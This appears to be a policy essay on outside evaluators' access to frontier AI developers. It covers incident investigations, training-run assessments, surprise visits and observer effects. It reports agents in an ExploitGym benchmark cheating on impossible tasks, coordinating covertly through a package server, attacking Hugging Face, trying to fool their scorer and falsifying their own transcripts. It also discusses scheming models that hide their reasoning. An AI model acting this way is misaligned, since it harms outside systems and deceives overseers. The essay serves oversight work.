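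People who want better audits disagree about how much the law should demand. Bauer-Kahan argues that strong requirements can prevent companies from running tests purely for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they only want to comply, which makes it harder for evaluators to win support for deeper changes. Both could be right, because the law is well suited to settling who appoints and pays the evaluator, where compliance is easy to check, but much less able to make engineers take the time to explain confusing software.

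The law does little to settle who investigates after something goes wrong. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", a narrow category covering death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face attack, which grew out of a test, did not trigger this duty, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). OpenAI therefore decided for itself whether to invite outside investigators, whom to invite and what they could examine.

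### The Hugging Face attack and the terms of the investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into software through a known weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI described as "highly persistent".

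Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible because nobody can use the weakness they involved to break in. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a system they downloaded software packages from, and it became their main message board.

To pass, an agent had to produce a secret code called a "flag". The agents quickly worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained a flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included such a check, but hundreds of agents tried to fool it, and on 11 July about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

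On 29 July, OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research for an outside investigation. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, from Redwood, would spend two days at its offices. They would answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only in tests?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
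5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had proposed for such investigations the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It had an interest in the answer, since a flaw in the benchmark would be a less worrying explanation than misbehavior by the model, but the question was also sensible because the benchmark included impossible tasks.

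Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered by the investigation as 7 to 13 July, but the investigators' own report gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later.

### What each limit left unknown

Some of the limits came from OpenAI and others from the size of the team. Each one left a gap in what Greenblatt and his co-investigators could establish:

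| Limit | What it left unknown |
|---|---|
| The period ended on 13 July | What the agents did after obtaining administrator credentials for Artifactory that day |
| Only seven questions | Whether similar incidents had happened before, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were good enough |
| No use of the main model | Whether it would attack again, or do something worse, in other circumstances |
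| No direct access to OpenAI's data systems | Whether OpenAI held relevant records that the investigators had not thought to request |
| Three people and six days | Whether the AI agents that did much of the analysis had made mistakes that nobody caught |

The cut-off date mattered because the trouble continued after it. OpenAI says that between 13 and 19 July, agents broke into parts of its own infrastructure. The investigators could not examine these break-ins, check OpenAI's account of them or see the company's report before it came out, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened.

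The restriction on the main model probably kept the investigators from answering the most important questions. With access, they could have given the model solvable tasks and impossible tasks in separate runs. If it joined attacks only when its task was impossible, fixing the benchmark might have removed much of the danger. If it also joined them when its task was solvable, the impossible tasks would not be the main cause. Transcripts show what the model did and wrote, but they can't establish what it would have done with a different task.

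The Decoder reports that METR's list of what a thorough investigation needs also includes using AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. In the deepest investigations, investigators would then remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changed. This would be slow and expensive, so METR suggests that narrower investigations could come first and give the public the basic facts sooner.

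By that standard, OpenAI's seven questions were a reasonable start. In less than a month from agreement to publication, the investigation established the very important fact that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had cooperated in an attack. The agreement's weakness was that it had no second stage, so when the report came out, nobody outside OpenAI had a right to find out how the behaviour had arisen.

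One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the United States. The reader suggested that the law should force companies to submit to an investigation if an incident is severe enough. Under such a law, an AI developer could no longer write its investigators' questions, just as airlines can't write the board's.

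### What four more days added

The investigators first visited from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about how it had put the data together, and again on 15 and 16 August, when it provided the fuller set of transcripts they had asked for.

For the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. By the end, it had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 90% of the activity on the message board.

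With the fuller set, the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so work out how the agents had organised their projects. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to make it look as though they had run a different command. A later search found at least 96 transcripts or episodes of this kind, all small experiments. An earlier search for deception had missed this behaviour.

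During their first two visits, the investigators also mistook "PHASEONE", a name that appeared all over the message board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent that had organised much of the work. A report written after the second visit would have contained honest mistakes about who was in charge.

Even with six days, the team had no time to absorb most of the latest results from three of the twelve automated searches it ran over the full set of transcripts. One of those three searches was for agents evading security checks.

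OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but the investigators had no right to them. The company could have ended their access after two days without breaking its agreement. A future agreement could let evaluators extend their stay when they can show that the evidence is incomplete. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that the developer grant requests for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator the reason. A written reason is itself useful evidence, because security is a more convincing reason for withholding a model's design than for withholding the dates of an incident.

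Evaluators may also be able to trade one kind of access for another. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of small neural networks, varying the depth of access to the model, the number of queries and the computing power available. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the answer to one query as the answer to another. An evaluator checking for unfair treatment could therefore accept shallower access in exchange for more queries, but one who suspects manipulation should not. These were controlled experiments, mostly on very small models, and the exact trade-offs won't carry over to a frontier developer.

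### Testing before training has finished

An agreement also has to settle when evaluators see the model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that the usual testing shortly before release comes too late to rule out that a model is scheming against its developer.

Apollo's argument starts from two things a scheming model would need to pass a test of the final checkpoint. It would have to choose when to misbehave well enough that it never did anything blatant while the developer was watching. Its reasoning would also have to be too obscure for anyone to work out from it what the model would do in other situations.

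A model might acquire these qualities gradually. Halfway through training, it might write openly about pleasing its graders to protect its own goals. Later it might stop writing this down, either because training had rewarded reasoning that looked better or because it no longer needed to spell it out. An evaluator who tested only the final checkpoint would miss the warning visible in the halfway one.

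Apollo admits that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in practice. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading developers that they need them. But some related evidence supports the general point. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, whom Charnock and colleagues cite, examined checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model and found that the rate at which it mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. Charnock and colleagues also describe an Anthropic checkpoint, known as Hacker-Opus, that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although Anthropic's automated evaluations had not shown it to be severely misaligned.

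Apollo Research proposes three kinds of assessment, which need increasingly different sorts of access.

In a checkpoint evaluation, outsiders test versions of the model saved at different points in training. The simplest method is to send the developer a fixed set of tests and have it return the results. Evaluators learn more if they can query the checkpoints themselves, because they can follow up on anything odd. Either way, they don't need to see any training data.

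A data inspection covers what went into training, including the example conversations, the practice tasks and the software that scored them. Evaluators might learn that a single faulty dataset taught the model to deceive its graders, which would be fairly easy to fix, or that hundreds of ordinary tasks each rewarded a little deception, which would be a much bigger problem. Apollo worries that a developer's own staff, who are usually in a hurry, will tend to settle on the easier explanation.

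A process review looks at how the developer responded when something went wrong. Suppose engineers notice alarming reasoning 50 times during training, and each time they add examples of nicer reasoning. If this fixes the underlying problem in 80% of cases and only hides it in the rest, the final model will pass its tests with ten hidden problems. Each correction was reasonable on its own, and an evaluator would find cause for concern only in a record of all 50.

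Developers' main objection is that training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Apollo separates secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that someone can repeat in a sentence or two, such as a trick for making training more efficient. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much anyone can take away. A trick is harder to protect once an outsider has heard it, so developers usually rely on a confidentiality agreement. A cautious developer could begin with an old training run, or with just the data used between two checkpoints that behaved very differently.

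Unlike tests before release, these assessments can run alongside training, so a thorough evaluation doesn't have to delay the product. They also make it easier to cover models that the company uses internally and may never sell. An internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and an agreement limited to planned releases might never have covered it.

### How long evaluators should stay

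Charnock and colleagues compare three lengths of engagement. A fixed engagement ends on an agreed date. A flexible one continues until the evaluators have met certain criteria, such as completing a set of tests. In a continuous one, evaluators stay at the company indefinitely, the kind of arrangement Amodei promised in September.

Fixed dates are easiest to plan around, which may persuade a reluctant company to take part. But the two sides have to decide how long the evaluation will last before the evaluators understand the systems. Two days at OpenAI may have looked reasonable until the investigators saw how much material there was.

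A flexible engagement handles such surprises better, but the two sides need to agree on when the work is finished. For the Hugging Face investigation, they might have agreed to continue until the transcripts covered 90% of the messages and the team had reviewed the results of every search. Without such a rule, a developer can argue that the evaluators already have enough evidence, or the evaluators can keep looking long after they have stopped learning much. A maximum length protects the developer from an open-ended commitment.

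Both kinds leave a gap after the evaluators' visit, when the company may change its models, monitoring software or agents' permissions. Unannounced visits could cover part of the gap. The continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues prefer would close it. Evaluators could also check whether the company fixes what they find, and would have to learn its systems only once.

Regulators in other high-stakes industries already keep inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. The country's bank regulator has a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and an American slaughterhouse can't operate without a federal inspector on site. But these inspectors work for the government, which doesn't need the company's permission to send them back.

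Evaluators who spend years at a developer will make friends there. They may come to see problems as the staff do, or hope to work for the company. This danger grows as they get to know the company's systems and people, which also makes them more useful.

Requiring evaluators to wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed reduces the temptation to please a future employer. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. AI evaluators might need a similar rule, but a long wait could deter recruits in a field already short of them, especially if the rule also covers the company's competitors.

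Rotating evaluators deals with friendship and habit, but the team loses some knowledge. If a new evaluator takes three months to learn a developer's systems, replacing the whole team every year would use up a quarter of its time. A team of six could instead replace two members each year, so that four always know the systems and nobody stays longer than three years. This still requires 12 trained people for every six years of work with one developer, even if nobody resigns, and most evaluation organisations are small.

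Where there aren't enough people to rotate, Charnock et al. suggest that the embedded team's colleagues outside the developer periodically review the team's findings. These reviewers would know less about the systems, but they wouldn't have to work alongside the engineers whose work they had criticised.

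## Choosing between announced and unannounced visits

Until evaluators have a permanent presence at a developer, someone has to decide when they visit and how much notice the company gets. A company can hide a condition if doing so takes less time than the notice it receives. With three days' notice, for example, it could rewrite a presentation but not retrain a frontier model.

Companies also have legitimate uses for advance notice, such as gathering documents, booking a room and making sure the right engineer is available. Some will use the time to fix a fault permanently, which achieves part of the visit's purpose before it starts. The danger is that a fault will disappear for the visit and return afterwards.

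### What a company can change in time

Some things an evaluator might want to see take much longer to change than others. The times below are rough estimates and will vary between companies.

| What the evaluator examines | Time needed to change it | Effect of a week's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings, slides and written summaries | Hours | The company can rewrite all of them |
| A backlog of unread alerts | Days | Staff can probably clear it |
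| Staffing levels and AI agents' permissions | Minutes to weeks | The company can change many of them, at some cost to its work |
| Behaviour that a model learned in training | Weeks to months | Very little |
| Stored checkpoints and protected logs | Hard to change at all without leaving traces | Almost none |

The disruption caused by hiding something matters as well as the time it takes. Within minutes, an engineer can revoke an AI agent's permission to delete files, but this also stops any work that depends on deleting files. A company could put up with that for a two-day visit, though probably not for three months. The change may also leave a log entry, which would let the evaluator compare the permissions on the day of the visit with those of a month earlier.

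An unprotected log may be as easy to tidy as a presentation. A log counts as protected only if the people whose work it records can't edit it, for instance because another organisation holds a copy. For a checkpoint, the developer can give the evaluator a "hash", a short code calculated from the file's contents, when it saves the file. If anyone later alters the file, its hash will no longer match the one the evaluator holds.

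Anthropic fixed a serious monitoring bug within a day of METR reporting it. If evaluators announced a visit one day ahead, a company that already knew about such a bug could fix it before they arrived.

Advance notice doesn't help a company hide faults it doesn't know about. Even a year's warning would not have helped Anthropic hide the environment variable that misled its monitoring software.

The notice period begins when anyone at the company learns of the visit, which may be well before the evaluator's official letter arrives. A request for six visitor badges can reveal the date. The notice period also continues after the evaluators reach the building. If they wait at reception for three hours to get laptops, the staff upstairs have that time to prepare.

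### What surprise adds to repeated visits

Suppose that engineers at a developer switch off its monitoring software on 25% of days because it slows them down. An evaluator who visits on one of those days has an 80% chance of noticing. A visit on a random day therefore has a 20% chance of finding the fault (0.25 × 0.8). If the evaluator makes four such visits in a year, the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

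1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.8)⁴ ≈ 59%

If the company gets notice and uses it to switch the software back on before three in four visits, on average, each visit's chance of finding the fault falls from 20% to 5%. The chance of finding it over the whole year falls to about 19%. The evaluator would need 18 announced visits a year to do as well as with four unannounced ones.

More generally, let *p* be the share of days on which the fault is present, *d* the chance that a visitor notices it when it is there, *h* the chance that the company hides it in time, and *n* the number of visits. The probability of detection is 1 − (1 − *p* × *d* × (1 − *h*))ⁿ. When *h* is zero, as it nearly is for a protected log, an unannounced visit is no more likely to find the fault than an announced one.

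The formula assumes that each visit is an independent chance to find the fault, which won't always be true. If engineers switch off the software only at weekends and evaluators come only on weekdays, the evaluators will never find the fault, however many visits they make. Evaluators may also miss a fault for the same reason every time, perhaps because they don't know which screen to look at. If a fault is present every day, four independent visits would find it 99.8% of the time, but four visits by someone who looks at the wrong screen each time would do no better than one.

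The example also assumes that the company would use its notice to hide something. Most research on how often organisations do this, and on whether surprise visits reveal more as a result, has been done in health care.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

The best test so far, a randomised trial in Denmark, found no clear benefit from surprise visits. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reported on 23 public hospitals that took part between August 2014 and March 2015. Teams of one doctor and one nurse checked whether departments met 113 standards on matters such as patient safety.

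The researchers told every hospital the date of a meeting where its managers would hear the findings, and let them all assume that inspectors would come in the two days before it. The inspectors came then at 11 hospitals, but about three months earlier at the other 12.

The hospitals with announced visits fully met the standards in 96.5% of checks, compared with 96.0% for those with unannounced visits. The rate was an estimated 0.6 percentage points lower with unannounced visits, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The researchers had expected unannounced visits to double the failure rate, from 5% to 10%. The interval rules out a gap that large, but not a smaller one that would still be important. If the failure rate were 3.5% with notice and 6% without, unannounced visits would reveal about 70% more failures.

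The hospitals also had little reason to prepare. Before the trial, everyone had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect any hospital's accreditation, its official certificate of quality. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who expected a visit may have chosen not to prepare. An AI developer that expects a published report has much more at stake, so the Danish result is weak evidence of how it would use a month's notice.

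A smaller Dutch study, *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013), had similar results. Inspectors visited nursing homes first without notice and later by appointment. The unannounced inspections gave them a better view of the care residents received, but did not reveal more risks or different ones. Announced inspections worked better for judging how a home was organised and whether it had what it needed to provide good care.

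The order of the visits makes the Dutch comparison harder to interpret. A home could have fixed some problems after the first inspection, leaving fewer to find at the second, but the inspectors would also have known more about the home by then, making problems easier to find. Either effect could hide a difference caused by advance notice.

In Australia, short notice changed some organisations' overall results, although individual ratings stayed much the same. *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes* (Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues, 2012) covers 20 health care organisations and seven general practices that received two days' notice. It compares their new ratings with those from each organisation's last inspection with longer notice.

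The two sets of ratings broadly agreed, but a significant proportion of the organisations would have had a different accreditation outcome. This can happen when many organisations are close to the pass mark, because one or two lower ratings can move them below it. The short-notice inspectors were also more critical of clinical work than of administration, perhaps because paperwork is easier to keep in order between visits than everyday practice. But the organisations may have changed since their previous inspection, and the inspectors checked only about a third of the usual criteria.

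*Short Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods*, a literature review for Australia's accreditation scheme, concluded that the evidence was too limited to say which approach worked better. Australia still made short-notice assessments mandatory for hospitals and day procedure services in July 2023, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Short notice accreditation assessment* (2024).

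### Deaths during surprise inspections

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without notice over several days. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examines whether patients fared better during these visits.

The study covered elderly and disabled patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, who entered 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. It compared about 245,000 admissions in weeks when the hospital had an inspection with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before or after. The patients in the two groups were similar, so the timing of the inspections was close to random.

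Patients admitted during inspection weeks had a 30-day death rate of 7.03%, compared with 7.21% for those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for small differences between the patients, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions. The confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. But when the researchers assigned inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the actual drop in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the changes they found with the random dates.

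At major teaching hospitals, deaths fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. The researchers couldn't identify what staff had done differently. The rate of one common hospital infection, deaths after cardiac arrest and two standard measures of patient safety did not change significantly.

This study had no announced inspections for comparison, so it can't show whether unannounced ones find more faults. It does suggest that people change how they work once inspectors arrive, even with no time to prepare. Engineers at an AI developer may therefore handle alerts more carefully during an unannounced visit than they did the day before. An unannounced visit can still preserve evidence of what staff had done or left undone before the evaluator arrived, such as a queue of 400 unread alerts.

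### Drug factories and nuclear sites

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has spent more than a decade trying to inspect foreign drug factories without warning. Its domestic inspections are almost always unannounced, but it has often given foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice, according to *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Several FDA investigators told GAO, which reviews federal agencies for Congress, that notice made it harder to see how a factory ran from day to day.

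In January 2014, the FDA began an initiative in India that cut notice of inspections to one business day or less. Staff in the agency's local office had been leaking inspections to the industry, according to Newsweek (2019), so an FDA official arranged the investigators' travel through the US embassy instead to keep the dates secret.

The FDA ended the initiative in August 2015. According to GAO, the agency had started without a sufficient protocol or criteria for judging the results, and it still needed to analyse the data. After about 19 months of inspections, it couldn't establish how much the shorter notice had helped. It did apply one lesson by no longer involving the factories in its investigators' visa and hotel arrangements.

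The FDA tried again with a more carefully planned pilot, which began in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024, it had carried out 114 inspections in India (94 unannounced) and 28 in China (16 unannounced), according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged* reports that the agency was still evaluating the interim results in January 2025.

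Four months later, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to other countries. It pointed out that its inspectors found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the United States, even though foreign companies often had weeks to prepare. Foreign and American factories may differ in many ways besides notice, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of notice. It does show that companies with plenty of warning still fail inspections, whether because they don't know about their faults, can't fix them in time or don't try.

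To measure the effect of advance notice, the FDA would need to compare similar factories, ideally by choosing at random which ones to warn. If investigators save surprise visits for the factories they already suspect, those visits will find more problems even if surprise makes no difference.

AI evaluators could compare announced and unannounced visits by writing down their criteria before the first visit and using a lottery to decide which visits to announce, but a clear result would take years. Suppose that announced visits find a serious fault 20% of the time and unannounced ones 40%. A trial with the usual statistical standards would need about 80 visits of each kind. With six developers and four visits a year to each, that would take almost seven years, and the developers' systems would have changed greatly by then.

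The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also inspects some sites at random and at short notice. Charnock and colleagues cite it, along with British food hygiene inspectors, as one of several bodies for which unannounced inspections are standard practice. The IAEA's example is evidence that surprise inspections are possible at secretive, closely guarded sites, but it doesn't show how much more inspectors learn from them. The agency also works under international agreements, while AI evaluators usually have only a contract.

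### Four ways to set the date

Since the evidence doesn't favour surprise in every case, the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Charnock and colleagues describe four approaches for developers that do not yet have evaluators on site all the time:

| Timing | How the date is set | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The developer agrees to each visit separately | Trying out a new kind of assessment | The developer can avoid scrutiny when it expects bad news |
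| Periodic | A fixed schedule, such as every three months | Tracking whether safeguards improve | The developer knows when to prepare |
| Event-based | An agreed trigger, such as a serious incident | Examining a sudden change in risk | The developer may have to report the trigger itself |
| Unannounced | The evaluator picks a date within an agreed period | Seeing ordinary working conditions | The visit is harder to organise |

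Periodic visits are useful even though developers can predict them. An evaluator who asks the same questions every three months can check whether the faults found last quarter are still there, and both sides can reuse the same agreement, laptops and security checks. But frontier AI changes so quickly that a developer could start using a new model internally the day after a visit and replace it before the next one.

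Event-based visits can fill some of these gaps. An incident, a jump in capabilities, or a decision to give agents more tools or wider permissions might trigger a visit, which can then focus on what changed. The developer and evaluators still need to agree in advance on how large a change must be to trigger a visit, since a developer busy with a release will be tempted to call the change small. Some triggers, such as the failure of a safety control, may come only after the harm has occurred.

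An unannounced visit can test whether the findings of a scheduled one still hold. Suppose evaluators visit in March and find that staff answer every alert within an hour. If they return without warning in May and find alerts that have waited nine days, the March result was accurate but unrepresentative. A company that knows such a visit is possible may also answer its alerts promptly all year.

Evaluators can combine announced and unannounced visits. They could use an announced visit to interview senior staff and learn how the systems fit together, which takes preparation on both sides, then return unannounced to look at alerts, permissions and staffing. The Dutch nursing home inspections support this division, since announced visits worked better for understanding the organisation and unannounced ones for seeing the care. Evaluators can examine stored checkpoints and protected logs on any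 convenient date.

Charnock and colleagues recommend periodic visits, with follow-up after important events, until continuous access is possible. They see the appeal of unannounced visits but doubt that these will be easy to arrange.

### Objections to surprise, and some replies

The practical objection to unannounced visits is that a developer needs time to vet evaluators, provide laptops and arrange supervision, so it can't safely give outsiders access to its systems without notice. Careless arrangements could expose the secrets that its security staff protect.

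The developer could do most of this in advance by clearing a group of evaluators at the start of the year and keeping their laptops ready. The FDA has had a similar arrangement in India and China, where investigators based in its local offices carried out some unannounced inspections without flying in from the United States. But GAO found that these investigators performed only a minority of the agency's inspections in either country. AI evaluation organizations have few staff they could keep on standby for such visits.

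A small group of cleared evaluators is also easy to recognise. If only six people can visit and two of them ask a friend at the company about hotels, the visit is no longer a surprise. The evaluators would have to share the date only with those who need to know it, as the FDA eventually did with its travel plans.

Unannounced visits could also disrupt a developer's work. Engineers may have to leave urgent tasks, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer might have to pause or modify a large training run for the visit. Evidence from health care is mildly reassuring. In the Danish trial, inspectors reported no sign that unannounced visits were more inconvenient than announced ones, and heard positive comments from hospital staff. Klerks and colleagues found that an unannounced inspection reduced the regulatory burden. A developer could reasonably expect more disruption than hospitals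 had, though, because hospitals don't have to guard anything like a frontier model from their inspectors.

The two sides could reduce the disruption by agreeing on a window, such as a quarter, without fixing the date. The company would then know roughly when to have people available. But if the agreement promises exactly one visit per quarter, the company can relax once that visit is over, and a visit in the second week would leave almost three months without another.

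A daily lottery avoids this. In a quarter with 60 working days, the evaluator could give each day a 1 in 60 chance of a visit, regardless of earlier visits. The company would get an average of one visit per quarter and could never rule out a visit the next day. But about 36% of quarters would have no visit, and about 26% would have two or more. The evaluator could add a scheduled visit so that every quarter has at least one.

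The developer might also exclude some days, for instance to protect the start of a major training run. It should name them before the quarter begins and keep them few, because otherwise it could use them for anything it wanted to hide. The evaluator can ask for the logs from those days later.

Sometimes the evaluator can replace a surprise visit with a surprise request for data. For example, the evaluator might name ten dates from the previous quarter at nine in the morning and ask for every alert from those days, along with a record of what staff did about each one, by five that afternoon. Nobody has to travel, and engineers can carry on with most of their work.

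A request for logs can also cover far more days than a visit, because logs include days when no evaluator was there. In the earlier example, the monitoring software was off on 25% of days and the evaluator noticed this 80% of the time, so each unannounced visit had a 20% chance of finding the fault. If the same figures apply to each day in the logs, checking ten random days gives an 89% chance of finding it (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 59% for four unannounced visits.

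A data request also gives the company notice, because staff have until the deadline to prepare a response. Eight hours may be too short for them to fake ten days of alerts by hand, but an AI company has tools that can produce plausible records very quickly. The evidence is therefore much more reliable if the logs were protected before the evaluator named the dates. To check present conditions, the evaluator can set a shorter deadline by asking an engineer to share a screen within the hour and show the agents' permissions.

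Data requests can't fully replace visits, since many conditions leave no record. A log may show that someone closed an alert after four minutes, but not whether they read it. To find that out, the evaluator needs to watch people work or ask them.

### Getting developers to agree

The hardest objection to unannounced visits is that developers who take part voluntarily can refuse them. The FDA can take regulatory action against a company that turns away its investigators or tries to delay them, but an AI evaluator without similar powers can only complain. If taking part means accepting unannounced visits, the most confident developers may agree and the others may decline to take part at all. The public would then get reassuring reports about the companies that least needed checking.

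An agreement can discourage refusals without any change in the law. The developer could commit to unannounced visits at the start of the year, before it knows what state its systems will be in on the day of a visit. The evaluator could then publish how many visits it attempted, how long it waited to get in each time and whether it was turned away. The developer could still refuse, but its customers and board would find out. Three refusals in a year would be much harder to explain than a single refusal during a fire drill.

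No frontier developer appears to have publicly accepted unannounced visits. Charnock and colleagues describe two embedded assessments, classing METR's work at Anthropic in March as ad hoc and the investigation at OpenAI as event-based. A private agreement could exist, because Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms of contracts that give evaluators deeper access.

The closest known arrangement to unannounced visits is probably the employee-like access that METR's team has had at Anthropic since October. If team members can open the monitoring software without asking first, they have much of what a surprise visit would give them, at least for the systems they can reach, but if they need permission each time, Anthropic still gets notice.

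Developers without such a team could start by accepting a few surprise data requests each quarter. These requests don't require a company to vet visitors or pause training, so it would need some other reason to refuse them.

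## Observing routine work and hearing from staff

A company's written procedures describe how staff should work. An evaluator who watches staff at work can learn whether they follow those procedures, how they respond to warnings, and who can overrule whom.

In the months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the letter takes this account from The New York Times, so it is second-hand. If it is accurate, an evaluator who had only read OpenAI's testing policy would not have known about the exchange. The lawmakers also complained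 that OpenAI left the warnings out when it answered an earlier letter in August.

### What an evaluator could watch

Charnock and colleagues include meetings, demonstrations and messaging channels among the ways to learn from a developer's staff. The most useful places to watch are probably those where somebody has to make a decision under pressure:

| Setting | What to look for | What would count as a finding |
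|---|---|---|
| Deployment meetings, where staff decide whether to release a model or start using it internally | What happens when someone objects | The release goes ahead although it breaks the company's own policy, and nobody records why |
| Incident reviews | Whether staff look beyond the first explanation, and who has to make the repairs | The same cause comes up in a third review, and nobody has made the repair agreed in the first |
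| Alert handling | Whether staff read what the AI agent did before they close the alert | Staff close alerts in batches, or can't say what would make them escalate one |
| Internal channels | Where people raise concerns and who answers | A warning about a safeguard gets no reply from anyone who could fix it |

A single lapse is rarely a finding, because a finding compares what people did with a rule or a claim and gives some idea of how often they departed from it. If an engineer closes one alert unread, the evaluator has an anecdote and a reason to look at more alerts. It helps evaluators to write down the rules and claims before the visit, because after a week in an unfamiliar office, almost anything can look alarming or normal to them.

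When a manager has overruled a safety researcher, the evaluator needs to know whether the manager had the authority to do so, had heard the objection and recorded the reason. The decision alone is not an audit finding, since the manager may have been right.

Evaluators who attend only some of the meetings can easily miss the important ones. Suppose a developer holds 12 deployment meetings in a quarter and managers override a safety objection at three of them. An evaluator who attends four meetings at random has about a 25% chance of seeing no override, and a higher chance if the company chooses the four.

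People may also settle a decision before the meeting starts. If a committee approves a major release in five minutes, the evaluator can trace the decision back by asking each person when they first knew the outcome and who told them. This will often lead to a messaging channel. For example, The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that this summer Balesni, an OpenAI safety researcher, used a Slack channel with about two dozen colleagues, including the chief scientist, to post a proposal against building models that hide more of their reasoning. An evaluator with access to the channel could have followed up on any replies.

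None of the four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November has access to its internal Slack, said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR's team at Anthropic has wider access, including to internal tools.

### How people change when someone watches

The observer effect is a change in people's behaviour caused by knowing that someone is watching. Hospitals have measured it by comparing how often staff clean their hands when an auditor is in the room and when only a machine is counting.

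*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* covers two rooms in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. In the second phase of the study, human observers found that staff cleaned their hands on 64.7% of the occasions when they should have. An electronic system recorded 70.6% at the same time. When no observer was present, the system counted 26,421 occasions, and staff cleaned their hands on 40.3% of them.

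The drop from 70.6% to 40.3% is the fairest measure of the effect because a machine did the counting both times. Some of the drop may have other causes. The count without observers used an enhanced version of the system and ran day and night, so it included hours when the unit may have had fewer staff. The sample was also small, covering two rooms in one hospital. But *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, a 2024 review, cites another study in which human observers recorded about three times as much compliance as an automated system did.

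Hospitals have tried to hide their auditors, with little success. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection specialist described a nurse who saw the auditors arrive and went to tell colleagues to wash their hands. Some hospitals recruited students as auditors, but staff worked out who they were after about a month.

The review finds that the effect of being observed is larger when people have many opportunities to do a task, usually neglect it and can easily do it properly. Reading alerts at an AI developer could well meet all three conditions. An engineer who normally closes alerts without reading them can start reading them when an evaluator arrives. Members of a deployment committee can also change how they behave in front of an evaluator, but they would find it harder to invent a convincing technical argument on the spot.

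The observer effect can badly distort an evaluator's estimate of ordinary practice. If staff handle a share *a* of alerts properly when watched and *b* when unwatched, and evaluators watch for a share *w* of the time, the true rate over the whole period is *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*. If *a* is 70%, *b* is 40% and evaluators are present on five of a quarter's 60 working days, they would report 70%, but the true rate would be 42.5%.

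AI developers already have something like the hospital's electronic counter, because alert-handling software can record when someone opened an alert and how long they spent on it. If staff typically spend six minutes on an alert during the evaluator's visit but spent 40 seconds in the month before, the evaluator has measured the observer effect and found a serious problem with alert handling. This works only if the records are complete, which the evaluator needs to check separately.

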